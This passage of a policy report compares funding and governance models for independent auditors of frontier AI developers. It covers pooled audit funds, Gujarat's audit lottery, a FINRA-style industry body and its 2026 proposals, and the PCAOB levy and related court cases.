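3. Three IVOs submit plans that specify the question, the version of the model, the methods and the evidence they need. They ask for $0.9 million, $2.4 million and $2.8 million. A committee, whose members serve fixed terms and must declare conflicts, rejects the cheapest bid because the team lacks cyber expertise. The second bidder audited the developer in the two previous years, so the committee picks the third under a published rotation rule.
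4. The developer shows that one member of the chosen team owns shares in a rival, and the IVO replaces her. An objection that the IVO has a reputation for harshness would fail.
5. The IVO asks for training logs, and the designation body agrees that they are necessary. The developer offers summaries instead. An arbitration authority rules that summaries are not enough, and its decision is binding. If the logs turn out not to exist, the IVO can report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the developer cannot pass by withholding records.
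6. The administrator pays in stages, after the IVO collects the data, delivers its evidence and submits the final report. It checks that the IVO followed its plan but does not need to see the findings.
7. The IVO reports two failures. The developer fixes one safeguard, and the IVO tests it again. The developer disputes the other finding, so the administrator pays a panel of uninvolved IVOs from the protected reserve to review it. If they cannot settle the matter, the disagreement stays on the record.
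8. The developer and the designation body receive the full report, and a regulator or court receives it if the developer has to correct something. The public receives a statement of what the IVO examined, the overall result and its limits.

The public statement could contain much less than METR can publish under its agreement with Anthropic. A pool makes it harder for a developer to punish an auditor, but it does not by itself give outsiders more information. Lawmakers would have to decide separately how much of each report to publish.

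Auditors also need to be assigned quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and Kalkar and colleagues note that leading companies release a new model about every two months. A separate tender for every release could take longer than that. The administrator could instead assign an IVO to a developer for two or three years and approve a new test plan for each major model. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor first needs time to learn about the client.

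### What carries over from factories to AI

Gujarat had enough auditors for a real lottery. Forty-two firms worked in the first year of the experiment, and more volunteered for the new system than it needed. There are far fewer AI auditors, and an IVO qualified to test models for cyber risks might be unable to assess biological ones. If five organisations can do a job but two have conflicts of interest and one is busy, only two are left in the draw. The developer can then guess which one will be assigned and try to build a relationship with it in advance.

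The remaining auditors may also think alike. Kalkar and colleagues point out that many evaluators share friends, former employers and views about AI risk with the developers' staff. Random assignment stops a developer from choosing the most sympathetic auditor, but it cannot correct an error that every auditor makes. Grants to new entrants address this more directly, but they take years to produce experienced teams.

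Having few developers makes it harder to catch a bad auditor by repeating a sample of its work. If each job has an independent chance q of a repeat, an auditor with n jobs a year faces at least one repeat with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At Gujarat's rate of 20 per cent, a team that audited 15 plants, the yearly maximum, would have about a 96 per cent chance of being checked at least once, counting each plant as one job. An AI auditor with two clients would have a 36 per cent chance. To raise that to 96 per cent, the administrator would have to repeat about 80 per cent of all AI audits, which would nearly double the cost. It would be cheaper to repeat a small part of every audit, such as a few important tests, and keep full repeats for serious doubts.

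Repeat audits are useful only if people agree on what a correct result looks like. In Gujarat, the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant, and auditors and colleges used standard instruments. But two honest teams can reach different conclusions about an AI model because one is better at drawing out its abilities. Paying auditors for agreeing with the second team could penalise the better auditor or encourage everyone to use the same simple tests. Kalkar and colleagues avoid this by paying for completed stages of work and forbidding bonuses for favourable results or for finding more failures.

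An administrator can check accuracy without a second audit if it knows the right answer beforehand. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which a supervisor secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Kalkar and colleagues similarly suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' normal work. A developer and the designation body could, for instance, hide a known flaw in a test version of a model. This would reveal auditors who had not looked properly, but only for the kinds of flaw the test's designers had thought of.

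The effect on emissions may be the hardest to reproduce. Plants had a reason to respond to honest audits because the Board could cut off their electricity, and it had done so to about 10 per cent of them in the year before the experiment. Kalkar and colleagues treat an IVO's findings as evidence for regulators, courts and insurers, who decide on the consequences. If none of them can act on a bad report, a pool may produce accurate audits without making models any safer.

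Given these differences, the Gujarat result is good evidence that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt the reports, but much weaker evidence of how much an AI pool would improve them. The case for the pool is strongest for routine tests that another team can repeat, and weaker for judgements about a company's management or about risks that nobody yet knows how to measure.

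### The power to choose who audits whom

When developers hire auditors, an auditor that loses one client can look for another. If the law sends all the work through a common fund, the fund's administrator is in effect the only client. It can withhold assignments from an auditor, or send a weak auditor to a developer it favours, as officials could under the state assignment that California's advisers suggested. By scoring the bidders' plans, it also influences which methods and risks get attention.

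Separating the administrator from the designation body limits this power only if the same people don't come to control both. If they did, an auditor that displeased them could lose its current work and its licence together. Even if the two stay separate, the designation body's quality reviews would influence future assignments under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal. This would reward careful auditors, but a biased reviewer could use a low mark to steer work away from a critic.

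Published rules can remove much of the discretion in assigning auditors. J-PAL, the research centre involved in the Gujarat experiment, reports in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that software there matches auditors to plants so that neither the regulator nor the auditors can influence the choice. Italian officials draw three names for each post, and the second or third steps in if the first is unavailable. AI audit assignments need more judgement because the auditors have different skills. Vannutelli found that random assignment worked better with more expert auditors, so a lottery that ignored expertise could lose some of the benefit.

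A committee could instead decide which bidders meet a published standard and then draw one at random. It would have to justify every exclusion, and outsiders could check those reasons more easily than a ranking of several good plans. Kalkar and colleagues allow either rotation or competitive selection among qualified IVOs, but competition leaves the committee more room for favouritism. A fixed price for each type of audit, as in Gujarat, would further limit favouritism, but it would be difficult to set for work that changes with every model.

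Rotation prevents an auditor and a developer from becoming too close, but it is a weak safeguard by itself. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, and auditors still falsified reports because they needed the next plant to hire them. Rotation is more useful when an outsider assigns the next auditor. It also has drawbacks in AI, since each new auditor has to learn the developer's systems, and with only two qualified auditors the developer always knows who will come next.

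Appeals protect a developer from an unqualified or hostile auditor, but broad rights of appeal would give it back the choice of auditor. A developer that can reject two of three qualified IVOs without giving a reason can choose the third. Kalkar and colleagues therefore accept only documented conflicts and gaps in qualifications as grounds for a challenge. Auditors also need protection, because an auditor that never wins an assignment may not know whether its plans were poor or its past findings were unwelcome. If it received written reasons for each decision, it could contest them on appeal.

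The administrator could also publish every assignment, the scores of the losing bids and the reasons for the choice, with trade secrets removed. Journalists and researchers could then check whether auditors receive less work after writing critical reports. With perhaps a dozen assignments a year, they might need several years to tell favouritism from chance. Until then, much would depend on who appoints the committee. Kalkar and colleagues would bar companies and IVOs from governing the fund, and they suggest that the designation body could sit outside government to protect it from political changes. But a government that controlled the appointment of the body's leaders could still influence the assignments without breaking any published rule.

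## An industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA

Developers who pay into a common pool have no part in running it. Under several proposals from 2026, the leading companies would fund a single standards body and help govern it, supervised by a government agency. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, which writes and enforces rules for the American brokerage firms that fund it. Firms have to join FINRA in order to trade. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, can overrule it.

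### How FINRA raises its money

FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) shows that it oversaw about 3,200 firms and 630,000 brokers in 2025 and spent $1.7 billion. Nearly all its income, apart from investment gains, came from five sources.

| Source | Income in 2025 | What determines the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory fees, after rebates | $990.9 million | Members' revenue, trading, brokers and branches |
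| User fees | $386.5 million | Services such as brokers' exams, registration and the review of advertisements |
| Contract services | $285.6 million | Work for stock exchanges and other regulators |
| Interest and dividends | $83.0 million | The size of FINRA's reserves |
| Fines and other income | $77.6 million | Mainly penalties on firms and brokers |

FINRA sets its regulatory fees by formula. According to its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026), the main fees are charges on each firm's yearly revenue, on its trades and for each broker it employs. A firm therefore owes the same amount when it is under investigation and cannot threaten to pay less, and FINRA cannot raise the bill of a firm it dislikes.

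Income from these fees rises and falls with the markets. Busy trading brought in more than FINRA expected in 2024 and 2025, so it returned $150 million to members. It has $2.3 billion in reserves for bad years, mainly from selling its stake in the Nasdaq stock exchange between 2000 and 2006. A 4 per cent return on those reserves would cover only about a twentieth of FINRA's spending, but the reserves themselves could fund it for more than a year. An AI body would have no such stake to sell, so unless developers paid for a reserve at the start, its first bad year could leave it dependent on their goodwill.

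FINRA tries to avoid profiting from the fines it imposes. It leaves them out of its operating budget, ignores them when it sets pay, and lets its board or finance committee spend them only on listed purposes, such as investor education and new technology. But the separation is incomplete. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $74.2 million in fines and $84.9 million of spending that fines could have covered. FINRA paid the difference from its reserves and surplus, so another dollar in fines would have saved it a dollar from those funds. This matters little for FINRA because fines are about 4 per cent of its income. For an AI body with a $100 million budget, a single $50 million fine could cover half the budget, so its founding law would need to send fines elsewhere.

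### Who governs FINRA

FINRA's board has twelve public governors and ten industry governors, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member of the industry. The board approves the budget, the fees and the rebates.

The public majority is thinner than it sounds. If a board has P public and I industry governors, and the industry votes together, the number of public votes it needs for a majority is

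k = ⌊(P + I)/2⌋ + 1 − I

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 12 and 10, k is 2. FINRA's industry governors represent firms of very different sizes and often disagree, so they may rarely vote as a bloc. But two public governors who have grown sympathetic to the industry could decide a close vote.

The other check is the SEC, which has to approve nearly all of FINRA's rules and can add or delete rules on its own initiative. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA has to file any new fee publicly with the SEC. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, checks how well the SEC does this.

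### How independent FINRA has been

Some of these safeguards followed scandals. In 1994 researchers discovered that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profit margins wide. FINRA's predecessor owned and policed Nasdaq at the time, and the SEC responded by requiring more public representation on the board. FINRA created a whistleblower office after Bernard Madoff's fraud came to light in 2008.

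*A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokers that fund it over the investors it protects. Brad Bennett, who once ran its enforcement department, has said that some large brokers find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA also has the power to label high-risk firms "restricted". It labelled none in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG identified at least 13 candidates from public records. SLCG works for law firms in securities disputes, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault, but others can check the records it used.

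FINRA's recent figures show that a steady income does not guarantee strict enforcement. Its disciplinary actions fell by 22 per cent in 2025, to 431, according to a law firm's count in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). Its staff shrank from about 4,200 to 3,700 that year, but it had enough spare money for the rebates, so a shortage of funds cannot explain the fall in disciplinary actions. Possible explanations include capture, the Trump administration's preference for lighter regulation, and a FINRA programme that lets firms fix problems informally. Unlike the repeat readings in Gujarat, which measured false pollution reports, this evidence does not measure how much misconduct FINRA misses.

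### The proposals for AI

In April 2026, Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student, proposed that Congress make every frontier developer join a self-regulatory organization (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). He argued that a company that spends longer on safety loses customers to one that does not, and that binding rules for all would remove this disadvantage. He wanted to build on the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association that already runs the AI Safety Fund, and to finance it with fees from its members. If a model crossed a threshold on a test of biological risk, for instance, its developer would have to run further tests before release. The Forum could fine a company that skipped them and suspend the model.

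In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) recommended an industry-funded "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, under a federal department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy. The FARO would eventually set technical standards. Until then, developers could hire auditors once a year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. The auditors would see predefined sets of documents and let the company respond to problems before finalising their report, which would go confidentially to the FARO. In the plan's early years, developers would therefore still pay their own auditors, and the public would learn very little. Walker's announcement of the paper, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026), describes the audits as voluntary.

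On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He expects most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need excellent staff and a great deal of computing power. It would choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model. Developers would at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model from any country would have to pass them before release in the United States. He adds in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that independent members should hold a majority on the board.

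The leaders of several rival companies welcomed the essay. Kahn also quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who wanted independent audits and a precise plan for moving from voluntary to compulsory testing. Hassabis does not specify who would decide that the tests were reliable enough. If the funders have a large say in that decision, the voluntary stage could last as long as they like. Axios contrasts Hassabis's plan with Dario Amodei's call for a public agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block unsafe models.

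Days later, Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Wall Street and Silicon Valley would both help set the standards. Wall Street was worried about cyberattacks, and Silicon Valley resented the government's improvised limits on new models. They did not specify how the government would fund the regulator.

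Thomas revised his design on 30 July. Developers would now elect the industry governors together instead of each having a seat, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. Funding would come from a charge on companies that supply computing power. The supervisor could ask for a rule on a subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate.

| Proposal | Main source of money | Who governs | When testing becomes compulsory | Position in December 2026 |
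|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | Fees from developers | One seat per developer, plus independent directors | From the start, by law | Replaced by his July version |
| Google, June | Industry | Independent and industry directors | After the body adopts technical standards | A company proposal |
| Hassabis, 14 July | Mostly industry | An independent majority | After the tests prove reliable | An essay with industry support |
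| Bessent's plan, July | Not settled | Not published | Not published | No public decision |
| Thomas, 30 July | A charge on computing suppliers | An independent majority of two or three | From the start, by law | Needs an act of Congress |

Hassabis had hoped the new body would start work before the end of the year, but as of December none of these plans had produced one. In early September the White House was reportedly still considering a FINRA-style body, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). Later that month Bessent warned the House Financial Services Committee, "We can't let these large labs have regulatory capture, because that will stop innovation." Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that he called for more open models instead. He did not explain how a regulator that those labs helped run would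 avoid capture.

By October the administration was relying on the voluntary White House accord, and Bessent was urging the industry to police itself. The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* reports that a new group under Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, had 120 days to advise on the federal government's role. That period ends in early February 2027, so a federal decision before the new year was unlikely.

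### What the largest companies would control

FINRA's regulatory fees average about $310,000 per member, so no single firm's payment is essential. An AI body might have only a dozen members. Suppose three of them each pay a quarter of its budget and the other nine share the rest. Economists measure this kind of concentration by the effective number of payers,

N = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is each member's share of the total. Here N is about 5, so the body would be as dependent on its largest members as if it had only five equal ones. Compulsory fees would prevent a member from leaving in protest. But three companies that supplied most of the budget could still lobby the supervisor to shrink it, or challenge their bills in court.

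Thomas's charge on computing would spread the cost more widely, since suppliers would pass it on to all their customers. A rate of 0.1 per cent would raise $100 million for every $100 billion that customers spent on computing. This would pay for 100 good engineers at the $1 million a year that Thomas expects each to cost, with nothing left for tests. The law would set a minimum rate to stop the industry from underfunding the body, and a maximum rate to limit the body's growth. The charge would reduce the influence of developers that rent their computing, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the largest suppliers, and all three also build AI models or own shares in leading developers.

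The body would also need computing power for its own tests. If it accepted this free from a member, it would depend on that company, as METR depends on free access to models. It could avoid that dependence by paying the market price and using several suppliers.

The body would also have to recruit from a profession that mostly works for the companies the body regulates. Thomas would let developers lend researchers to the committees that draft the rules, and have the body's permanent staff run the tests. The borrowed researchers would know the latest systems well, but they would return to employers whose models had to pass the tests they had written.

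These forms of influence become more serious if the body can keep a model off the American market. Hassabis would exempt start-ups whose models fall below the frontier, but a start-up begins to threaten the leading companies at roughly the point where it reaches the frontier. It would then have to submit its unreleased model to a body whose board included its competitors, and wait up to 30 days for the result. The leading companies would also have advised on the early tests. Thomas replies that the cost of complying is trivial for anyone who can spend billions on training. That answers the objection about cost, but not those about delay or rules that favour one kind of business.

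A rule requiring developers to monitor every use of their models shows the difficulty. A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply fairly easily, but a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot follow every copy. Such a rule might prevent real harm, but it would also remove a cheap competitor. Hassabis would give the open-source community seats on the board, but its representatives could be outvoted. Thomas would have the government supervisor decide which developers count as frontier and set the rules for open models. This is a stronger protection because the incumbents would not vote on those questions.

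Google's influence began before any such body existed. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that the company is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Google's paper assigns cyberattacks and weapons to the new regulator and leaves issues such as jobs, privacy and copyright to other policies. If the regulator's board later wanted to test for discrimination, its founding law might not allow it.

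Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development. Competitors that agree to delay their products normally risk an antitrust case, and *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats antitrust law as the main limit on industry self-regulation. Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for safety. Developers could then agree to pause when a danger appeared, but they could also claim that an agreement to protect their profits was a safety measure. The exception would be harder to abuse if it covered only decisions that the supervisor had approved and explained in public.

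The members will probably also watch one another. As Thomas notes, a strict test burdens some developers more than others, so there will usually be one that wants it enforced. Journalists and officials could also follow a dozen companies much more closely than the SEC can follow thousands of brokers. Rivalry protects less where the leading developers' interests coincide, as they do on the size of the budget and the treatment of newcomers.

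Thomas also worries about political control. He writes that since the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter, a president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor will follow the president's wishes. He would therefore let only the board remove its own members and give them terms longer than four years. But the supervisor would still approve the budget and could veto new governors.

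Thomas's method of choosing independent governors would also give the industry a veto over the people who are supposed to restrain it. Each candidate would need a majority among the industry governors as well as among the independent ones, a rule Thomas intends to produce governors whom the industry respects. If ten industry governors sat on the board, five could keep out a known critic by withholding their votes.

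### The Council on Foreign Relations design

A design that the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published on 23 July tries to limit what industry money can influence. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, doubt that the composition of a board is enough to protect it. They warn of "composition drift", in which public representatives acquire new conflicts of interest and the board gradually moves away from the public's priorities. They would divide the work into three parts with separate finances:

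- **Standards.** Only money from outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- **Shared testing tools.** Developers would pay for these and could lend engineers to build them, perhaps through MLCommons, an organisation that runs common AI benchmarks.
- **Evaluations.** Public-interest institutions would test the models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest combining RAND's experience of classified work with the Center for Democracy & Technology's knowledge of civil rights.

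The division uses the funding with the fewest conflicts of interest to write standards. This matters because a lenient standard helps every developer it covers, while a lenient evaluator helps only one company at a time. Writing standards also costs much less than large-scale model testing, so a modest public grant or donation could pay for it. However, Nguyen and colleagues do not identify a neutral payer. Donors to AI safety have their own interests and convictions, and a government grant would give officials influence over the standards.

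If developers build the only software that can run a certain test, they also influence what evaluators can measure. Open code and an outside review of each tool would reduce this risk.

Nguyen and colleagues would also have a developer promise, in one agreement, several years of funding and access to its models, including those it uses only internally. Suppose a developer signed for five years at $20 million a year and wanted to shut the evaluators out after a critical report in the second year. Canceling their accounts would break the whole agreement, so the developer could not do it quietly and keep advertising its support for independent testing. This protection weakens as the fifth year approaches, as it did for Meta's Oversight Board whenever the trust needed more money. A law requiring both payment and access would not expire this way.

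An AI standards body would face a secrecy problem that FINRA does not. An evaluation may reveal a new way to attack a power grid, and a body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues propose open ratings for the public, detailed findings for the developer and classified reports on dangerous abilities. A small group with security clearances would pass on intelligence about threats, but the government would not write the tests. They want these limits in place before the first sensitive finding, because officials tend to classify more and more without a defined boundary.

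### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

A private body that can shut companies out of a market also faces a constitutional challenge. In March 2022 FINRA fined Alpine Securities, a broker in Utah, $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion for allegedly charging customers unreasonable fees, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. Alpine sued, and two of its arguments matter most for AI. One relies on the private nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not give a private organisation government power without adequate public supervision. The other is that FINRA chooses its own officials, although the Constitution's Appointments Clause restricts who may choose officials with significant federal authority.

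Alpine won a limited victory in November 2024, when a federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling it through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A firm expelled that way could be out of business by the time the SEC looked at the case. The majority did not decide whether FINRA's structure violated the Appointments Clause, according to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024). FINRA then changed its rules so that the SEC reviews such expulsions before they take effect. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

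The case returned to a lower court, where Judge Beryl Howell ruled for FINRA on 23 April 2026 because Alpine and an affiliate had not adequately supported most of their claims. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that their remaining claim, a right to a jury trial before FINRA can impose penalties, would have to go directly to an appeals court. Alpine said it would appeal. FINRA therefore keeps its powers for now, but the Supreme Court has not settled whether they are constitutional. In March another federal appeals court also ruled for FINRA, in Smith v. SEC, though Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* describes that decision as a procedural win that contained a warning about the substance.

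A developer could bring similar claims against an AI version. Thomas tries to answer the nondelegation objection by requiring the supervisor to approve every rule and allowing it to enforce the rules directly. This would make the body easier to defend in court but give political appointees more control over it.

The appeals court's ruling on expulsion is the part most relevant to testing before release. If judges treated a ban on a frontier model like the expulsion of a broker, the supervisor would have to review the ban before it took effect. A review could take months in a securities dispute, but a dangerous model might need a decision within hours. The supervisor would need its own experts to decide. Without them, it could only endorse what the industry's body had told it. FINRA advertises that its work costs taxpayers nothing, but an AI equivalent with the power to ban models would need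 a capable public agency above it, which Congress would have to fund separately.

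## The levy that funds the US overseer of financial auditors

A public supervisor of private auditors can operate without asking Congress for money every year. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies on American stock markets, sets standards for their work and punishes bad audits. It gets most of its funding from a compulsory levy on the audited companies. A similar body for AI could oversee IVOs and other auditors that developers pay, a job that California and the federal bill leave to ordinary government departments.

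### From Enron to a compulsory fee

Before 2002, American audit firms largely supervised themselves. They reviewed one another's work, and a panel funded by the profession's trade association, the Public Oversight Board, oversaw the reviews. In 2000 the panel planned special reviews of whether the large firms were obeying the rules on independence from their clients, but the profession's representatives refused to pay for them. Enron collapsed the following year. The telephone company WorldCom, which had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, went bankrupt in July 2002, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the same month.

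The Act set up the PCAOB as a private nonprofit. The SEC appoints its five members, only two of whom may be, or have been, certified accountants. Under the Act's funding section (*Accounting standards* in the U.S. Code), the Board collects an "accounting support fee" from companies that sell shares to the public and, since a 2010 amendment, from brokers and dealers. The fee does not count as US public money, and Congress does not have to vote on it.

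Audit firms pay only registration and annual fees, which the Board subtracts before it calculates the levy. An audit firm therefore can't weaken its inspector by withholding money. Most of the cost falls on the audited companies, and therefore on their shareholders, who benefit from honest accounts. A levy on AI developers would reproduce this separation only if the body it funded supervised AI auditors. If the body tested models itself, it would be examining the companies that fund it.

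Three smaller provisions in the Act would suit an AI body:

- Fines go to scholarships for accounting students, so the Board cannot balance its budget by punishing more firms. Congress has to release this money first.
- The Treasury could advance the Board's first-year expenses from money the SEC had not spent, because a new body has bills before it has fees.
- A second fee, calculated in the same way, funds the private organisation that writes American accounting standards. Nguyen and colleagues wanted money from outside the industry for AI standards but did not identify a payer. A compulsory fee would still come from industry, but no company could withdraw it over a standard it disliked.

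### How the Board raises its money each year

The PCAOB's budget for 2026 took ten months to settle. In March 2025 the Board sent the SEC an outline of its plans, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). The SEC replied with guidance, the Board drew up a preliminary budget, and the two staffs met several times to discuss it. The SEC responded with a "passback" letter on 26 November. The Board adopted a budget on 19 December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January 2026. Since the SEC can press for changes at every stage, its final approval shows little about how much it changed the budget.

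The budget came to $362.1 million. The fee was $306.0 million, of which public companies owed $280.3 million and brokers and dealers $25.7 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). Each company's share depends on its market value:

fᵢ = F × Mᵢ / Σ Mⱼ

Here fᵢ is the charge to company i, F is the total due from all public companies, Mᵢ is the company's average market value over the previous calendar year, and Σ Mⱼ is the sum of those averages for all paying companies. If the paying companies were together worth $70 trillion (an illustrative round number), a company worth $1 billion would owe about $4,000.

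According to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, ordinary companies worth $75 million or less pay nothing, and neither do investment funds worth $500 million or less. Larger funds count at a tenth of their value. A company's bill may fall even if its shares rise, because only its value relative to the others matters. Companies exempt from the fee still need audits, and the Board still oversees their auditors.

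A company has 30 days to pay, after which it owes interest at 6 per cent a year. More seriously, its auditor cannot sign a clean audit opinion until it has paid. The Board makes exceptions for debts of less than $50, for companies with a pending petition against their bill and, once per bill, for a company that needs the opinion for an SEC filing or to issue securities. A company can petition only over its classification or the calculation, so it can't refuse to pay because it dislikes an inspection. Non-payment is also a violation of law that the Board may report to the SEC, according to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*. An AI levy could include a similar ban, forbidding IVOs to certify a developer with unpaid fees, though this would have little effect where certification is optional.

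Thousands of companies share the cost. Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit* reported that the Board billed more than 8,500 companies in an early round. Just under two-thirds owed $1,000 or less, while the top 1,000 owed 87 per cent of the total. Even the largest payer therefore has little leverage, and most of the others have no reason to spend money fighting the bill.

The government can still delay a small part of the PCAOB's spending, even though the fee is not public money under the law. The White House budget office applies automatic federal spending cuts to the PCAOB, so the Board had to set aside $20.6 million, or 5.7 per cent, of its 2026 budget. It gets the money back a year later, as it did with the $22.8 million it set aside in 2025.

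### Whether inspections improved audits

Nobody has tested PCAOB inspections with a random draw like the one in Gujarat, so researchers have relied on differences that law and timing happened to create. The Board also oversees foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, but some governments, including China's, long refused to let its inspectors in. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the Board could inspect with those it couldn't. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive the next year and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections became possible, which makes it less likely that the inspected auditors were better to begin with.

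Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett compared US companies that came under the new regime at different dates, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year. After the change, share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits or losses. This suggests that investors trusted the reported figures more, but it does not directly show that the accounts became more accurate.

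Inspections also drove weak auditors away. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies after the Act, and that they tended to be worse than the firms that stayed. Their former clients became more likely to receive a warning from the next auditor that they might not survive. American companies had many other audit firms to choose from. If strict inspection drove out two of the five organisations able to audit a frontier model, the remaining audits might be better, but there would be too few.

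The Board's inspection results are harder to interpret. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024, about two decades after inspections began. These figures overstate the problem across the market because the Board picks many risky audits. For 2025, Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* gives about 9 per cent for PricewaterhouseCoopers, or six of 64 audits. The better results at the largest firms came out under a mostly new board and a changed inspection programme, so they could reflect better audits, a different selection of audits or more lenient inspectors.

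Audit firms have also tried to cheat the inspections. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest firms, paid the SEC $50 million to settle a case over its use of leaked lists of audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and over cheating on staff exams. Former PCAOB employees who had moved to KPMG were involved in the leaks. The lists let KPMG improve the paperwork for only the audits due for inspection. Staff at an AI supervisor would face the same temptation to leak, since the organisations they inspected would be among their most likely future employers.

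Together, the studies are reasonable evidence that inspections improved audits, but they measure quality indirectly and cannot show how much the levy contributed. A board with the same inspectors and a secure yearly appropriation might have done as well.

### Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB

Congress originally protected the Board's members as well as its funding. The SEC could dismiss a member only for wilfully breaking the law, wilfully abusing the position or failing, without good reason, to enforce the rules.

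Beckstead and Watts, a small accounting firm in Nevada, challenged this arrangement in court after the Board criticised its audits and opened an investigation. The Free Enterprise Fund, an advocacy group to which the firm belonged, sued with it, and the case reached the Supreme Court. The justices assumed that the President could dismiss SEC commissioners only for serious failings, so Board members had two layers of protection from the President. The President could not remove a member whose poor work fell short of the legal grounds for dismissal, or remove the commissioners for keeping that member.

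In June 2010 the Court ruled by five votes to four that this double protection was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that it left the President unable to ensure that the laws were faithfully executed. The Court removed only the limits on dismissal, so the Board kept its powers and its fee, but the SEC could now dismiss members without giving a reason. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the SEC already had ample control through its authority over the Board's budget, rules and penalties. He also feared that the ruling would put the jobs of hundreds of other officials in doubt.

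SEC chairs of both parties have since replaced the Board's leaders. Jay Clayton, who now heads the administration's AI task force, appointed five new members in 2017 when he chaired the SEC. In 2021, after Joe Biden became President, the SEC dismissed William Duhnke, whom Clayton had chosen as the Board's chairman. If Thomas is right about Trump v. Slaughter, SEC commissioners have also lost their protection from removal, and the President can remove those who refuse to remove a Board member.

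An AI body with the same structure would have a legally secure income from developers' fees, but its leaders could still lose their jobs over a report that embarrassed a company the President favoured.

### Attempts to abolish, restaff and shrink the Board

In 2025 the Board came close to losing its income as well. House Republicans added a provision to that year's large tax and spending bill that would have abolished the Board and moved its work to the SEC. The bill also targeted the protected income of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Senate was using a procedure that allows budget measures to pass by a simple majority. In June its parliamentarian advised that the provision did not qualify, and the Senate dropped it. The obstacle was only procedural, so Congress could still abolish the levy with an ordinary law.

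The SEC could make other changes without Congress. It forced out the Board's chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025, and appointed a new chairman and three other members in January 2026. The chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at Ernst & Young, one of the largest firms the Board inspects, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). Another new member, Mark Calabria, came from the White House budget office. Logothetis retired from Ernst & Young in 2019, and his experience may help him recognise a bad audit. But his appointment shows that a former partner of an audit firm can run the supervisor even when the firms don't fund it.

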